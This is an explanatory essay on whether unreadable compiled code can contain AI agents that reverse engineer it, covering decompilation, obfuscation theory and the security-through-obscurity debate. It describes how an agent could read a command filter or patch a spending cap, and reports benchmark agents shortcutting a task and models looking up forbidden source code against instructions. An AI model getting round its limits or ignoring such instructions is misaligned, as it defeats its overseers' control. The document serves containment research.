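# Can unreadable code contain AI agents that are able to reverse engineer it?

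## What compiling hides and how containment comes to depend on it

Programmers write software in languages such as C, Rust or Go, which people can read but a processor cannot run. A compiler translates this source code into machine code, a long sequence of numbers in which each short group stands for one small operation, such as copying a value, comparing two values or jumping to another point in the program. The resulting file is called a binary. Companies that sell software usually ship only the binary and keep the source code private.

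Reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, without its source code. It has long been slow, specialist work, and a fair amount of software depends on that for protection. For example, phone apps contain passwords and desktop programs contain licence checks that anyone could, in principle, find. Code opacity is how hard it is to work out what a program does from its binary alone.

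AI agents can now reverse engineer compiled programs too. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps with little human direction. People also want to contain agents, which means setting limits on what an agent can read, change or reach that hold whether or not it cooperates. Some of the limits people set are inside programs the agent can access, and they work only as long as the agent can't understand the machine code. Do such limits still hold against an agent that can read, run and edit binaries? If not, which limits hold when the agent can read everything?

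### What a compiler throws away

Compiling runs in stages, and each one loses some information about the source code. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring variable names, gives the example of comments, which are left out when the parsing stage turns the text into a tree of the program's structure. Indentation and line breaks are lost there too. Later stages turn loops and if-statements into plain jumps, and turn a record with named fields into a set of distances from a memory address. Optimisation obscures the original structure further, since the compiler may copy a small function into every place that calls it, or repeat the body of a loop several times to reduce the number of jumps.

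*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reviews 405 studies from 1973 onwards. It lists what a binary lacks or only partly keeps, including variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about types (whether a number is a price, a date or a position in a list).

Some of this loss is optional. A compiler can store names and types in the binary as debugging information, which helps programmers trace faults. Symbol stripping removes function and variable names from a binary without changing how the program runs. It also hides little of the logic. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models that recover source code, found that stripping mainly made the recovered code harder to read.

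Compiling has to preserve the program's behaviour. The processor runs only the binary, so the binary must contain every comparison, constant and branch that can affect the result, in a form the processor can follow. A program can keep part of itself encrypted until it runs, but it must then decrypt that part on the machine running it. The exception is a program that fetches some of its code or its answers from another computer.

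### One discount function in three forms

This C function takes 10% off large orders for members of a shop's loyalty scheme:

```c
/* Members get 10% off orders of 50.00 or more. */
unsigned discounted_price(unsigned price_cents, int is_member)
{
    unsigned discount = 0;
    if (is_member && price_cents >= 5000)
        discount = price_cents / 10;
    return price_cents - discount;
}
```

A compiler for ordinary PC processors, with optimisation switched on, can turn this into 32 bytes. In hexadecimal (base-16) notation the first twelve are `89 f8 85 f6 74 19 81 ff 87 13 00 00`. Hardly anyone reads that directly. Disassembly is the same machine code written out as readable processor instructions, one per line, with the address of each on the left:

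```
401130  mov   eax, edi          ; copy the first input into the result
401132  test  esi, esi          ; is the second input zero?
401134  je    40114f            ; if so, jump to the end
401136  cmp   edi, 0x1387       ; compare the first input with 4999
40113c  jbe   40114f            ; if it is no larger, jump to the end
40113e  mov   edx, edi          ; this line and the next three
401140  mov   ecx, 0xcccccccd   ;   divide the first input by ten
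401145  imul  rdx, rcx
401149  shr   rdx, 0x23
40114d  sub   eax, edx          ; subtract that from the result
40114f  ret                     ; return the result
```

The notes after the semicolons are for the reader, and a disassembler would not print them. Names like `eax` and `edi` refer to registers, which are small storage slots in the processor.

For ordinary compiled code, this step is close to mechanical and loses almost nothing. Compiling had already removed the comment and all the names. The value of the variable `discount` now just passes through a register. "At least 5000" has become "more than 4999", which is equivalent for whole numbers. The division by ten is the hardest part to recognise, because the compiler replaced it with a multiplication by a huge constant and a shift, which processors do faster.

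Decompilation goes a step further and reconstructs source-like code. Ghidra, a decompiler that the US National Security Agency released as open source in 2019, would print something close to this:

```c
uint FUN_00401130(uint param_1, int param_2)
{
  if ((param_2 != 0) && (4999 < param_1)) {
    param_1 = param_1 - param_1 / 10;
  }
  return param_1;
}
```

The decompiler has recovered the if-statement and the division by ten, but not what they mean. Nothing in its output connects `param_2` with membership or `param_1` with money, and the function's name is only its address. Hex-Rays, another widely used decompiler, would label the two inputs `a1` and `a2`, as *STRIDE* (2024) illustrates with a function that has lost its debugging information.

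Real programs decompile less cleanly than this. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists the common problems: placeholder types such as `undefined4`, raw memory offsets, and long chains of jumps where the source had loops. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), the decompiler turned a data structure for points into two unrelated arrays of numbers.

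According to Kohli and colleagues, a conventional decompiler lifts the disassembled program before producing C-like text. Lifting translates the machine code into a higher-level form that the decompiler can analyse. (Lifted code can also be used to run a program on a different kind of processor.) The decompiler then traces how values and jumps flow through the lifted code, fits if-statements and loops to the pattern of jumps, and infers types from how the code uses each value.

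No decompiler can be sure of recovering the original source text, because many source programs compile to the same binary. Source code containing `price_cents > 4999`, for example, could have compiled to the same 32 bytes. Shimane and colleagues therefore describe the aim as preserving the program's behaviour and recovering source-level structure where possible.

For containment, what matters is mostly the code's behaviour, and the decompiled version shows exactly when the discount applies. The missing names slow a reader down by only a few seconds in a function this small, but in a program with thousands of functions, working out what each one is for can be most of the job.

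### Watching, changing and protecting a binary

Reverse engineers can learn what a program does without reading its code. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) distinguishes static analysis, which examines a binary without running it, from dynamic analysis, which observes it while it runs. Most serious work combines them. Before reading the disassembly, someone with the discount function could run it on a few hundred prices and see where the output starts to drop.

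Patching means changing a program's behaviour by editing its binary. In the twelve bytes above, `87 13` is the number 4999, stored with the lower byte first. Overwriting those two bytes with `0f 27` changes the number to 9999, so the discount starts at 100.00. Anyone who knows which two bytes to change can do this without the source code or a compiler.

Software makers have two main tools for slowing reverse engineering. One is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) compiled a 15-line function, not much more complicated than the discount example, in five ways: plainly, with each of three obfuscation techniques, and with all three together. One technique adds fake branches behind a test whose outcome never varies. In their binary, the test checks whether x(x − 1)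 is even. The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so one side of the branch never runs, but a reader who misses this has to make sense of both sides.

Anti-tamper protection is code that tries to detect or resist being modified, debugged or run in a foreign environment. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, covers it in its standard for mobile apps, where the *MASVS-RESILIENCE-4* control is meant to make it as hard as possible to observe or manipulate an app while it runs. This protection makes an attack harder, but the program still has to run, so its code still contains the behaviour.

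### Three ways a limit can lean on opacity

The most familiar way is to put a secret in the binary, such as a password, a key or the answer to a test. Yarbo's Android and iOS apps for its yard robots did this. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the apps contained a login, shared by every user and device, for the servers that carry the robots' messages. Anyone who decompiled the app could follow live data from the company's whole fleet and send commands to any robot whose serial number they had. MITRE's *CWE-798*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes extracting a password from a binary as "usually very simple".

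Test designers can make the same mistake with agents. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 262 reverse-engineering tasks in which agents must find behaviours hidden in programs. An early build of one program still contained the internal name of its hidden behaviour as readable text. An agent searched the file for text, found the name, and located the trigger without any reverse engineering.

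A binary can also hide the rule a check uses to decide. For example, desktop software that asks for a name and a matching serial number may contain no list of valid serials, only a calculation that turns a name into one. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) built small programs of this type to test agents. The agent has to submit a script that produces correct serials for names it has never seen, so finding one working pair isn't enough. An owner can change a leaked password, but has to ship a new rule to replace one that someone has worked out. If the filter that decides which commands an agent may run is a binary on the agent's own machine, an agent that can read the binary can learn exactly which commands it allows.

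In the remaining case nothing needs to be secret, and the limit rests on the assumption that the program is too hard to alter. OWASP's *MASVS-RESILIENCE-2* gives two examples of people running modified apps on their own phones, to cheat in a game or to use premium features without paying. The person cheating already knows the game's rules and changes the program that enforces them. A spending cap on an agent depends on the same assumption if the agent can edit the program file that enforces it. MITRE's *CWE-602* covers the case where a server relies on a check performed by the user's copy of the software, and recommends repeating the check on the server.

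Developers often come to depend on opacity without deciding to. According to MITRE's *CWE-656*, developers who don't believe users can reverse engineer a program are more likely to put the login check inside it. This also happens in industrial control products. MITRE cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in such products from ten vendors. Several vendors had hard-coded passwords or keys into their products, and several had left authentication to the user's side.

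### Limits that never needed it

According to the same MITRE entry, a mechanism relies on obscurity if knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, that designers should assume the enemy knows everything except the key. Many limits on agents pass the MITRE test.

File permissions are the clearest example. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked them to write a new program that behaves identically. They wanted the agents to learn by running the original, not by decompiling it, so they made the file execute-only, which means the operating system runs it but doesn't let the agent read its bytes. Publishing this arrangement in full didn't make it less effective. But it protects only the file. All 200 programs are open source, so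 a model may remember some of the code from its training.

Information can also be kept from an agent by leaving it out of the agent's environment. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) grades software-engineering agents against a hidden list of criteria, in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the agent worked. The list is added only after the agent's turn has ended, so even an agent that is very good at reading files can't read it during its turn.

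CrackMeBench has both sorts of limit in one experiment. The binary in the agent's workspace contains the rule for valid serials, and by design only the binary's opacity protects that rule. The names that David and Gervais use for scoring are on the host computer, outside the container, so skill with a decompiler doesn't help an agent reach them.

Written instructions work only if the agent follows them, so they aren't containment. Yang and colleagues gave four models open internet access but told them not to look up the source code. A panel of nine model judges flagged three of the four for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, although the judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. Yang and colleagues cut off internet access for the benchmark itself.

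## The dispute over security through obscurity

Security through obscurity means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Most security engineers use the phrase as a criticism, but companies keep relying on it, and a few researchers have argued that it's sometimes the right choice. The dispute began with military ciphers, long before anyone sold compiled programs. A limit on AI agents that holds only while nobody can read a binary is a newer example of security through obscurity.

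### The case against secret designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article with six rules for army ciphers. Armies had begun to send large numbers of messages by telegraph, and an enemy could capture a codebook on the battlefield. The second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that its users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

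Together, the two rules deal with what happens after a leak. If the enemy gets a key, the army picks another, and the old one can't decrypt later messages. If the enemy learns the design of a cipher that was safe only while the design was secret, the damage is much worse. The army has to invent a new cipher, issue it to every unit and retrain the operators, and the enemy can read its messages until it has finished. A design is also harder to keep secret than a key, because more people have to know it and it may stay in use for decades.

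Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system, an assumption now called Shannon's maxim. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which cipher they are facing, and replied that an unknown cipher can count as part of the key. If the enemy has to consider sixteen possible ciphers, the work is multiplied by sixteen at most, the same as adding four bits to the key, and modern keys usually have at least 128 bits. Shannon also replied that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out the system.

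Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the rule into computing with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it's good enough for them. Saltzer and Schroeder added that it isn't realistic to keep a system secret once it has been widely distributed, and this applies to any program on general sale.

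DVD copy protection relied on secrecy and failed. Dusko Pavlovic (2011) explains in *Gaming security by obscurity* that the film on a DVD is encrypted, but the key has to be on the disc too, or nobody could play it. The protection therefore depends on people not knowing where to look. Programmers who wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers worked out the system, and the industry body behind it pursued them in court until the case ended in 2004. It couldn't just change the key, because the design was already in every player.

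### What hiding a design can buy

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, which is the time, money or computation an attacker needs to defeat a defence. One of their examples was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all would take 53 days for someone typing one every ten seconds, but less than half a second for a computer that tries a million a second. The work factor of a password therefore depends on the attacker and their tools.

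Most arguments for obscurity are about work factor, the effort needed to break a system. Suppose an agent's command filter still works even if the agent knows all its rules. Keeping the rules secret takes little effort and makes an attacker spend time discovering them. Kerckhoffs's rule allows this, because it requires only that the system not *depend* on secrecy.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, tried to work out when secrecy is worth having. His example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but one who jumps clear will avoid the pit next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one, and they don't share what they learn.

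Defenders can limit what attackers learn from repeated attacks. Swire points out that they can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that each attack is like the first again. They can also use defenses that stay hidden when they work. An intruder learns where a pit is by seeing someone fall into it, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Firewalls, packaged software and encryption have neither advantage by default, because attackers can easily probe them again and again.

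Swire's later article on the subject sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of that article, lists the four resulting types:

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

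An army knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defence, so publishing the details mostly helps the enemy. Thousands of strangers may depend on the same software, and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or order them all to install a fix, so software's defenders gain more from disclosure than an army does.

The model doesn't quantify either effect. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about the article, calls it "semi-mathematical", since it only ranks factors such as learning per attack as high or low. Some evidence suggests that disclosure can help attackers substantially. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study from 2015, found that full public disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. However, publishing a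 specific flaw helps an attacker far more than publishing a design does.

For binaries, the most useful part of the debate is an exchange on a security mailing list. Swire had suggested that a program might freeze up when attacked. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire answered that this isn't always possible, for example when the program is running on someone else's system. Both points seem right, but they apply to different situations. An agent with a copy of a binary can study it for as long as its budget lasts, and can do so without alerting anyone. If the agent can only send requests to a program on another machine, the owner can limit the attempts, watch them, and change the program between them.

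Pavlovic disputes Kerckhoffs's principle using a distinction from game theory. A poker player has secret cards and also habits, such as how often they bluff. In a game of *imperfect* information only the cards are hidden, while in a game of *incomplete* information the habits are hidden too. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game of imperfect information, with the keys as the cards and the design as the habits. Pavlovic argues that security is a game of incomplete information, so a defender can improve the odds by studying the attacker's methods and obscuring their own.

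To support this, Pavlovic describes a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back wherever the attacker pushes will lose, because the attacker can see the whole border and strike at the weakest point. A defender who gives up a little ground to watch the attacker's moves can eventually win. The game gives a good reason to watch attackers but a weaker one to hide a program, since nothing in it corresponds to an attacker taking the defender's software apart.

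Pavlovic mostly agrees with the other side on that question. Reverse engineering is effective enough, on average, that a defender shouldn't rely on its being hard, and some proofs about obfuscation support this. Pavlovic therefore assumes that attackers can read the system's code, and proposes making the *attack* obscure instead. An attack might be quick to run but extremely hard to devise, even for someone who has read the code. This approach would also satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defence doesn't depend on hiding the design. In Pavlovic's extreme example, nobody could break the system without also producing a proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open problem with a million-dollar prize. An attacker who stole a million dollars this way would leave behind a proof worth more than that. Pavlovic offers the approach as an idea for future research, not as a working system.

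### Anderson's argument that open and closed systems are equal

So far, disclosure seems to help attackers in some cases and defenders in others. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out exactly. He called a system open or closed according to how hard it is to find flaws in it, and noted that compiled code is partly open because people can disassemble it.

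The argument uses reliability growth theory, which predicts how software improves as people test it and fix what they find. Suppose that bug number *i* causes a failure *rᵢ* times per hour of testing, on average. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e^(−rᵢt). The expected failure rate at that point, *E*, is the sum over all the bugs of each one's rate multiplied by the chance that it's still there:

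E = r₁e^(−r₁t) + r₂e^(−r₂t) + … ≈ K/t

Testing tends to remove the most obvious bugs first. After 1,000 hours, bugs that show up every ten minutes are almost certainly gone, and bugs that show up once in a million hours hardly affect the overall failure rate. For a large program, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is close to *K*/*t* over a wide range of *t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. The average time to the next failure is therefore *t*/*K*. If *K* is 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing to average 10,000 hours between failures.

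Now suppose that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the 2005 version of the argument, quotes an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. With λ = 4, *K* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the formula gives these results:

| Who has the source code | Testing done, in hours with source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
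|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,500 | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 40,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,500 | 2,500 hours |

The first two rows show Anderson's result. Without the source, the testers do only a quarter as much testing and miss more bugs, but the attacker also needs four times as long to find a bug.

The third row shows the advantage a software company hopes for when it tests with the source and ships only the binary. Anderson expected most of this advantage to disappear, because outside testers without the source soon do most of the testing. If 50 employees test for 1,000 hours each, 50,000 outside testers would match them after 100 hours each, even if λ were 100.

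The fourth row can apply even though attackers rarely have source code that testers lack, because λ also depends on people's tools. If a program's testers worked from the binary with older tools, and an attacker then gets an agent that can read the binary about as easily as source code, the attacker's expected time falls from 10,000 hours to 2,500. Defenders can use the same agents, but they would need another 7,500 hours of testing at the new speed to bring the attacker's expected time back to 10,000 hours. A sudden drop in λ therefore helps attackers first, even if both sides gain equally in the end.

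Anderson lists the assumptions behind the result: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it's found. The last assumption is the most obviously unrealistic. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. Anderson also notes that most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. If attackers can use a flaw the day they find it and defenders take months to remove it, making flaws easier to find helps the attackers more.

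Independence can also fail. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special cryptographic processors, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry took an interest in how these worked. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks had been very weak evidence that the design was good.

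Attackers have another advantage, whether or not the code is open. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so has about a one in a thousand chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses.

The amount of testing is an input to Anderson's formula, but in practice it depends on what people choose to examine. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models that choice. Its simplest version has two hackers and two systems, one open and one closed. Examining the closed system lowers a hacker's payoff by *k*, while examining the open one doesn't lower it. Each hacker is either good and reports any flaw they find, or bad and exploits it. Bad hackers gain more from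 finding a flaw.

A hacker will examine the closed system only if the better chance of being first to find a flaw is worth the cost, *k*. Suppose *k* is 2, and finding a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one. The bad hacker will choose the closed system if it improves their chance of being first by more than 20 percentage points, but the good hacker needs an improvement of more than 50 points. Closed systems therefore attract a larger share of bad hackers, and a flaw found there is more likely to be found by a bad hacker. Park and Park extend this to many hackers and many systems.

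Their simple model has an exception. If the cost of examining the closed system, *k*, is more than half of what a bad hacker would gain, examining it may not be worth anyone's while, and the result no longer has to hold. So obscurity can work in this model, but only by making the search too expensive. If agents make reverse engineering cheaper, *k* falls and fewer systems qualify for the exception. The closed system also becomes more like the open one, and at *k* = 0 the two are identical.

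### Two different questions

I'd expect much of this disagreement to remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because the two sides are often answering different questions.

The two sides judge a defence by different standards, and it can meet either one without meeting the other. Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether the defence is sound once the opponent knows the design. Swire, and people who defend secrecy as an extra layer, ask whether hiding the design delays an attacker long enough to be useful.

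Pavlovic's example of a child-proof lock illustrates the difference. The lock has no key, and anyone who understands the mechanism can open it, so it fails Kerckhoffs's test. It still keeps a toddler out of the medicine cabinet until the child is old enough to work out the mechanism. But its success against toddlers is no reason to use it on a bank vault, which has to keep out adults.

Whether a delay is useful depends on what happens before it runs out. Kerckhoffs thought that battlefield messages mattered for only a few hours, so a cipher that takes a week to break may be good enough for an order to attack at dawn. A licence check has to last as long as the product is on sale, and one person who defeats it can share the result with everyone else. Delaying an agent that has a copy of a binary by a few hours helps if someone is watching and can step in, but does little if the agent can work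 overnight unwatched.

A filter that is sound even when an agent knows all its rules stays sound when decompilers improve. But unreadable code that delayed last year's agents may delay this year's much less, so anyone relying on that delay has to keep measuring it.

### Opacity as temporary friction

In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (2026), Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec applies the old argument to security products that run on customers' computers. At least some of the logic these products use to decide what is malicious has to be on or near the customer's computer, where an attacker can study it. Makers of these products often assumed that attackers wouldn't understand this logic. Elze concludes that a product that works only because its logic is hard to inspect offers "temporary friction" rather than durable security.

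This is close to Shannon's 1949 argument that one must expect a system to be found out eventually, except that it now happens sooner. Elze reports that language models cut analysis that used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks down to days, although people still had to check the results. This comes from the consultancy's internal work, so it is better evidence that analysis has become faster than of how much faster. Elze doesn't call the products worthless and accepts that the barriers still exist, but advises assuming that attackers already know what a product misses and relying more on defences that don't depend on hidden logic.

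Elze also considers the objection that vendors can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and should have an advantage because they have the source code and better test equipment. But a vendor's fix must go through testing and a staged release, which takes weeks or quarters, while an attacker can use a finding within days. Anderson's argument assumes that someone fixes each flaw as soon as it's found, and of its assumptions, this one fails most clearly. Park and Park describe the same problem across the software industry, where automated tools now find flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them, and the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing.

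## What theory proves about hiding a program

Most obfuscation only delays people who want to understand a program. In 2001, cryptographers proved that no method can hide every program from the most skilled readers. Weaker kinds of hiding are possible, though, and one is simple enough for any programmer to use.

### What perfect hiding would mean

Suppose the discount function from the first section runs on a shop's server. Customers can send it prices and see the results, but they can't see the code. Then the shop gives each customer an obfuscated copy to run at home. The obfuscation is perfect if customers can learn nothing from the copy that they couldn't have learned by sending prices to the server.

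Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P), which has to give the same outputs as P and can't be vastly bigger or slower. For every efficient attacker A, there must also be an efficient simulator S such that, whatever program P is,

Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] ≈ Pr[S^P = 1]

The attacker can run, read or take apart the obfuscated program, while the simulator can only send inputs to P and see the outputs. Both try to answer the same yes-or-no question about P, and their chances of answering yes must be almost identical. An obfuscator therefore fails if its code lets an attacker answer even one question that no simulator can answer from queries.

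No obfuscator, even a perfect one, can hide a fact that is easy to learn from the program's outputs. For example, a customer could find the 50.00 threshold in at most 32 queries by trying prices and halving the range each time.

### Why no method works for every program

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no virtual black-box obfuscator works for all programs. They designed a program that gives away a secret to anyone who has a copy, however well obfuscated, but not to anyone who can only send it queries.

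The proof starts with two random numbers, A and B, which could each be 128 bits long. Two programs contain both numbers:

```python
def C(x):
    return B if x == A else 0

def D(program):
    return 1 if run(program, A) == B else 0
```

C returns B when its input is A, and 0 for any other input. D takes a whole program as input and tests whether that program behaves like C on A. It runs the program on A for a limited number of steps and returns 1 if the answer is B.

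The proof also needs a decoy, Z, which returns 0 for every input. Someone gets D and a second program, and has to say whether the second program is C or Z.

1. With obfuscated copies of both programs, this is easy. They run D with the second program as its input. An obfuscated C still returns B on input A, because obfuscation preserves behaviour, so D returns 1. If the second program is Z, D returns 0. They don't have to understand any of the code.
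2. If they can only send queries, asking the second program doesn't help. C and Z differ only on input A, and each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being A.
3. Querying D doesn't help either. D needs the text of a program, and they have seen only the second program's answers, not its text. They can write programs of their own and submit those, but D returns 1 only for a program that outputs B on input A, and they know neither number.

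People with the code are always right, while people limited to queries can do barely better than a coin toss, so the definition fails for a pair of programs.

To break obfuscation for a single program, the proof combines C and D into one program, F, whose first input is a switch. F(0, x) runs C on x, and F(1, x) runs D on x. Someone with an obfuscated F can make two copies, fix the switch at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and give the 0 copy to the 1 copy as input.

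This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length. Circuits, which are programs with a fixed number of input bits and no loops, need an extra step because the obfuscated C may be too long for D to take as input. The paper's solution is to give people an encrypted copy of A and let them run C on the encrypted bits, one logic gate at a time. They never see A, but D can still check the final answer.

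If D returned A and B instead of 1, anyone who fed the obfuscated program to itself would get both secrets and could write out the full source code. In a plain-language essay about the theorem, Barak considers the much more modest goal of stopping attackers from reconstructing the source code of programs that are hard to learn from their inputs and outputs. The counterexample rules out a general method for that too.

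Quantum computers don't offer a way round the theorem. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) proves that virtual black-box obfuscation is also impossible in general when the obfuscator produces a quantum state instead of a program, even though nobody can read out all the information in such a state.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular licence check or command filter is impossible to hide. F is unusual because it takes programs as input and tests them against its own secret. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) argues that practical programs are unlikely to reveal their internal state in the way counterexamples like F do. The remaining options are to hide only certain kinds of program or to accept a weaker definition of hiding.

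### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and the co-authors proposed a weaker definition in the same paper. Take any two circuits of the same size that give the same output for every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, means that after obfuscation nobody can efficiently tell which of the two they have:

if C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, then iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable

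For example, one programmer might write the discount test as `price_cents >= 5000` and another as `price_cents > 4999`. With iO, nobody could tell which version the shop had used. The counterexample from 2001 doesn't apply to iO, because C and Z give different outputs on input A and iO's definition covers only programs that behave identically.

iO is easy to achieve if cost doesn't matter. As *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) points out, one way is to replace the program with a table of all its inputs and outputs. For prices up to 1,000.00 and a yes-or-no membership field, the discount function would need about 200,000 rows. Both versions of the test produce exactly the same table. However, each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows, so a program with a 128-bit input would need more rows than anyone could ever store.

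The table also shows how little iO guarantees. The table hides how the programmer wrote the function, but anyone can use it to look up the price at which the discount starts. iO can't hide anything that every program with the same behaviour would reveal. For example, if a program sends a password to a server, every equivalent program sends the same password.

Whether iO hides a particular secret depends on whether *some* equivalent program of similar size hides it. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved in 2007 that efficient iO is the best possible obfuscation in this sense. Suppose a method M can hide the secret in P. M(P) behaves exactly like P, so iO(P) looks the same as iO(M(P)), provided P is first padded to the size of M(P). Anyone with M(P) could run the obfuscator on it, so iO(M(P)) can't reveal more than M(P) does. Therefore iO(P) also hides the secret, even if nobody knows M.

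This is of limited use to developers because they usually can't tell whether a suitable M exists for their program. If none exists, the best possible obfuscation may still leak the secret.

### Building iO from established assumptions

Researchers proposed the first candidate for all circuits in 2013. Over the next seven years, they based their constructions on new mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, presented at a conference in 2021, instead used four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

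- Learning with errors (LWE): take many linear equations in some secret numbers and add a small error to each. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret numbers. With them, the results should look random.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), here with large numbers: the equations are similar, but most are exactly right and a few are completely wrong, and nobody knows which.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator: a function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
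- SXDH: in certain mathematical groups, someone who sees g^x and g^y can't tell g^(xy) from g raised to a random power. This has to hold in two groups that a special map links together.

If all four assumptions hold, the obfuscator is secure. The proof needs them in a strong form, in which attackers will almost certainly fail even with much more computing time than cryptographers usually allow them.

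Earlier work had shown that LWE, SXDH and the simple generator were enough when combined with a second, more specialised generator. This second generator's output had to be computable from its private seed using nothing more complicated than products of two secret values. Jain and colleagues used LPN to build this generator. Their construction disguises the simple generator's seed with LPN equations and makes the disguised seed public. Few of the equations are wrong, so a formula based on them gives most of the output correctly, and the private seed contains a short correction for the rest.

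The construction also worsened the outlook for black-box hiding. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proved that if iO exists for all circuits, black-box hiding fails for large families of ordinary cryptographic programs, not only contrived ones, when the attacker also has certain extra information. These families include all pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce random-looking outputs, and many encryption programs. The extra information can depend on the program's public design alone. The result rules out the full black-box guarantee for these programs, but it doesn't mean that attackers can extract the key from every one.

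Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a large quantum computer would break one of the four assumptions, SXDH, which fails if someone can efficiently undo powers in the groups. Researchers have tried to build iO from lattice problems, the family that includes LWE, because these are expected to resist quantum computers. But according to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025), all current lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, many of them already broken, and it's still unknown whether iO that resists quantum computers exists. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin) also describes structural weaknesses in assumptions in which the attacker gets hints about an LWE problem.

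SXDH may also have a more immediate problem. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), The New York Times reported from unnamed sources that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. The groups used for SXDH normally come from elliptic curves, so the finding could matter for iO, but the companies haven't released enough detail for outsiders to tell. They say the new US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the main ones rely on close relatives of LWE.

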